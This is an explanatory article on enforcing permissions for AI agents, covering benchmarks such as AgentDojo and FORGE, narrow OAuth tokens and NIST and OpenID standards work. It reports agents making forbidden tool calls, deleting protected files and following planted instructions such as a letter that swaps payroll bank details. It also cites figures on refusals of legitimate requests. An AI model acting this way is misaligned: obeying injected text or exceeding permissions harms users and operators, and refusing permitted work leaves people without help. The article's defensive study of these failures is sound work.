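*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on how an assistant may use its permitted tools. Every forbidden call in the benchmark used such a tool but broke a rule about the call's arguments, the record involved or the circumstances. One of the ten types of rule limited users to their own records. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98% of the test cases designed to provoke them. With the rules in its prompt, it still did so in 13% to 15%, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

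A separate guard model, trained to judge each call, let forbidden calls through in about 8% of cases, which is better but still far too many for payroll data. Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with complete checks in code. They see guards as useful where a company has written its rules only in ordinary language. A rule that employees may read only their own payslips is easy to write in code, so a company has little reason to leave it to a model.

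A model may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that rules in a prompt do not supply data that the model cannot see, such as who owns a record.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of permission checks. Its program, FORGE, intercepts each action and checks it against written rules before it takes effect. FORGE takes the user's identity and role from validated credentials. In one test, a group of agents looked up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval, and the user needed the right role. When these rules were only in their instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none. They reached the correct answer in all 15 runs both with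 and without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

The zeros in these tests show that the code worked as intended, but they do not estimate how often an attacker would find a gap. FORGE, for example, cannot block an action that bypasses the points where it intercepts calls.

Failure rates for models are also uncertain, in their case because they depend on how failures are counted. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran 14,294 trials in which models might delete protected files. The average failure rate was 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which delete commands counted. Leong has withdrawn the main interpretations in an earlier version of the paper, including its use of the 1.2% figure alone.

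### Why narrow credentials do not stop prompt injection

Hagverdiyev separated the model's mistake from its consequence. Let C be 1 if the model requests something outside the user's task, and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 if the service carries out the request, and 0 if it does not. Harm then requires both:

H = C × E

A narrow token can change E but has no effect on C.

The experiment tested five small models on 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Each model read material with planted instructions and chose its next action. Hagverdiyev then sent the resulting request to the service under four conditions, resetting the data each time. One condition used a broad token, and the other three limited the request to the actions and resources the task needed. Because the request was the same in every condition, differences in the results could not come from a model behaving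 better in one of them.

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and the harmful share of valid decisions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% across models. With the narrow permissions, it carried out none of them and refused no permitted requests. Two of the narrow conditions added DPoP or a separate program for policy decisions, but the service already carried out no out-of-task requests without these additions, so the test does not show whether they add protection against prompt injection.

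Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand, so they were unusually exact. The result shows what correct permissions can do, but not that a company could produce them for every request.

In Leong's experiment, a monitor outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside a token's scope was lost. But in 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid token still caused deletions that the token allowed.

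The planted letter in the payroll example could do the same. If Alice asks for a summary and her token is read-only, the payroll system rejects any change to her bank details. But if she asks the assistant to update those details from the letter, her token has to allow the change, and the attacker's account number can pass every check. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to OAuth scopes, which permit a kind of operation without specifying its details. It proposes limiting each permission to the exact operation the user's task implies, such as one payment to one account.

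Another approach is to track where information came from. Palumbo and colleagues tested two such policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection. With a defence that only repeated the user's request to the model, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict policy that blocked important actions once untrusted text had entered the conversation cut this to 0.6%, but the agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%. A similar drop would be expected under the stricter overlap rule, which would let an assistant do little after reading a stranger's ticket. A more flexible policy checked whether the user had requested each action and where its details came from. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks.

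### Objections to stricter checks

People who see too many permission questions may approve them without reading, and Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about repeated logins. But a system can check every call without asking the user each time. In the payroll design, the plugin compares two employee numbers without Alice noticing. In tests on a single machine, Uppala's proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare a filtered tool list.

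Asking for confirmation is more useful for rare, high-stakes actions. A draft standard described by the OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent attempting a payment above a set limit. The system notifies the agent that the payment needs approval, a manager decides through the company's usual process, and the system checks the rules again before the payment goes ahead. Having a manager decide would also address the weakness in the ServiceNow case, where the impostor could answer the agent's confirmation questions. But managers can tire of questions too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, counts only five that place a low burden on users and enforce permissions predictably in code.

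An access token that expires after an hour limits the damage from theft but may interrupt an agent that runs all night. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived access tokens. A stolen refresh token can be as useful to a thief as a long-lived access token, so operators need a way to revoke it.

Expiry can also serve as a checkpoint. Zhou and Zhang argue for reassessing permissions as the work changes. If Alice leaves the company overnight, for instance, an agent she started should lose access to her employer's records. The OpenID draft would let an agent save a reference to a pending request and resume after approval, so it would not need to hold a powerful token while it waits.

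The best-supported objection to narrow permissions is that they block useful work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this with 600 task descriptions from an invented company. Limits based on an employee's department cut the risk-weighted total of agents' permissions by 27.9% compared with no limits. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions each task needed increased the reduction to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks then lacked at least one necessary permission. The 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake.

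On the same job, Claude Haiku 4.5 omitted needed permissions less often, in 11% of tasks, but granted unnecessary ones in 42%. Noyan had set a 10% limit for missing permissions before the experiment, and neither model met it. An attacker who can influence the task description can also influence which permissions the model predicts.

| Test | Effect on unwanted access or actions | Effect on useful work |
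|---|---|---|
| Uppala, tool filter compared with prompt | Forbidden choices fell from 4–37% to 0% | Success rose by 4 points for one model, fell by 12 for another and barely changed for the third |
| Hagverdiyev, narrow tokens | Harmful actions fell from 9–38% to 0% | No permitted request refused |
| Palumbo and colleagues, drug labels | Unauthorized lookups fell from 40 to 0 | All answers correct in both conditions |
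| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo, flexible policy | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Task success fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| Noyan, permissions predicted for each task | Weighted exposure fell by 84.4% | 21% of tasks lacked a necessary permission |

The controls interfered little with agents' work when people could state the rule exactly, and a lot when a program had to guess what a task needed or whether to trust a piece of text. Rules can even improve the work. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents handled airline customers' requests under detailed company rules. When FORGE blocked an action, it gave the reason so the agent could correct itself, and average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

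The MCP rules sensibly recommend starting with minimal scopes and asking for more when necessary, but the smallest sufficient scope is not always obvious. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined Google's published list of permissions for 517 programming interfaces. Where an operation accepts several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a wider dilemma in which fixed rules handle open-ended requests poorly, while a model that sets permissions as it goes may set them differently from one run to the next.

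### Standards work on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) opened a consultation on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked how organizations should identify agents, decide what they may do, record their actions and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In November 2026, however, the centre was still accepting comments and had not settled on a demonstration, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI").

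So far, NIST has mainly argued that agents need established identity practices more than new inventions. In a post based on the responses, NIST describes many of the challenges as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". The shared secrets at ServiceNow and the unchecked record numbers at McHire support that view. A second post in the series, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on October 27.

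NIST published separate final guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines are not specific to agents, but they apply to the kind of credential that attackers stole from Drift.

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, is working on both identity and permissions. Its community group on AI identity discusses problems and proposals, and its working groups write the specifications. In June 2026, one working group adopted two drafts. One covers the approval process in the payment example. The other, COAZ, would let an MCP tool publish the permission checks that a call requires, so that a gateway or another system could enforce them.

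COAZ might have helped with the Jenkins triggerBuild flaw, but only if the developer had declared the right permission and something had enforced it. The working group still plans to revise both drafts and test whether different companies' products can work together using them.
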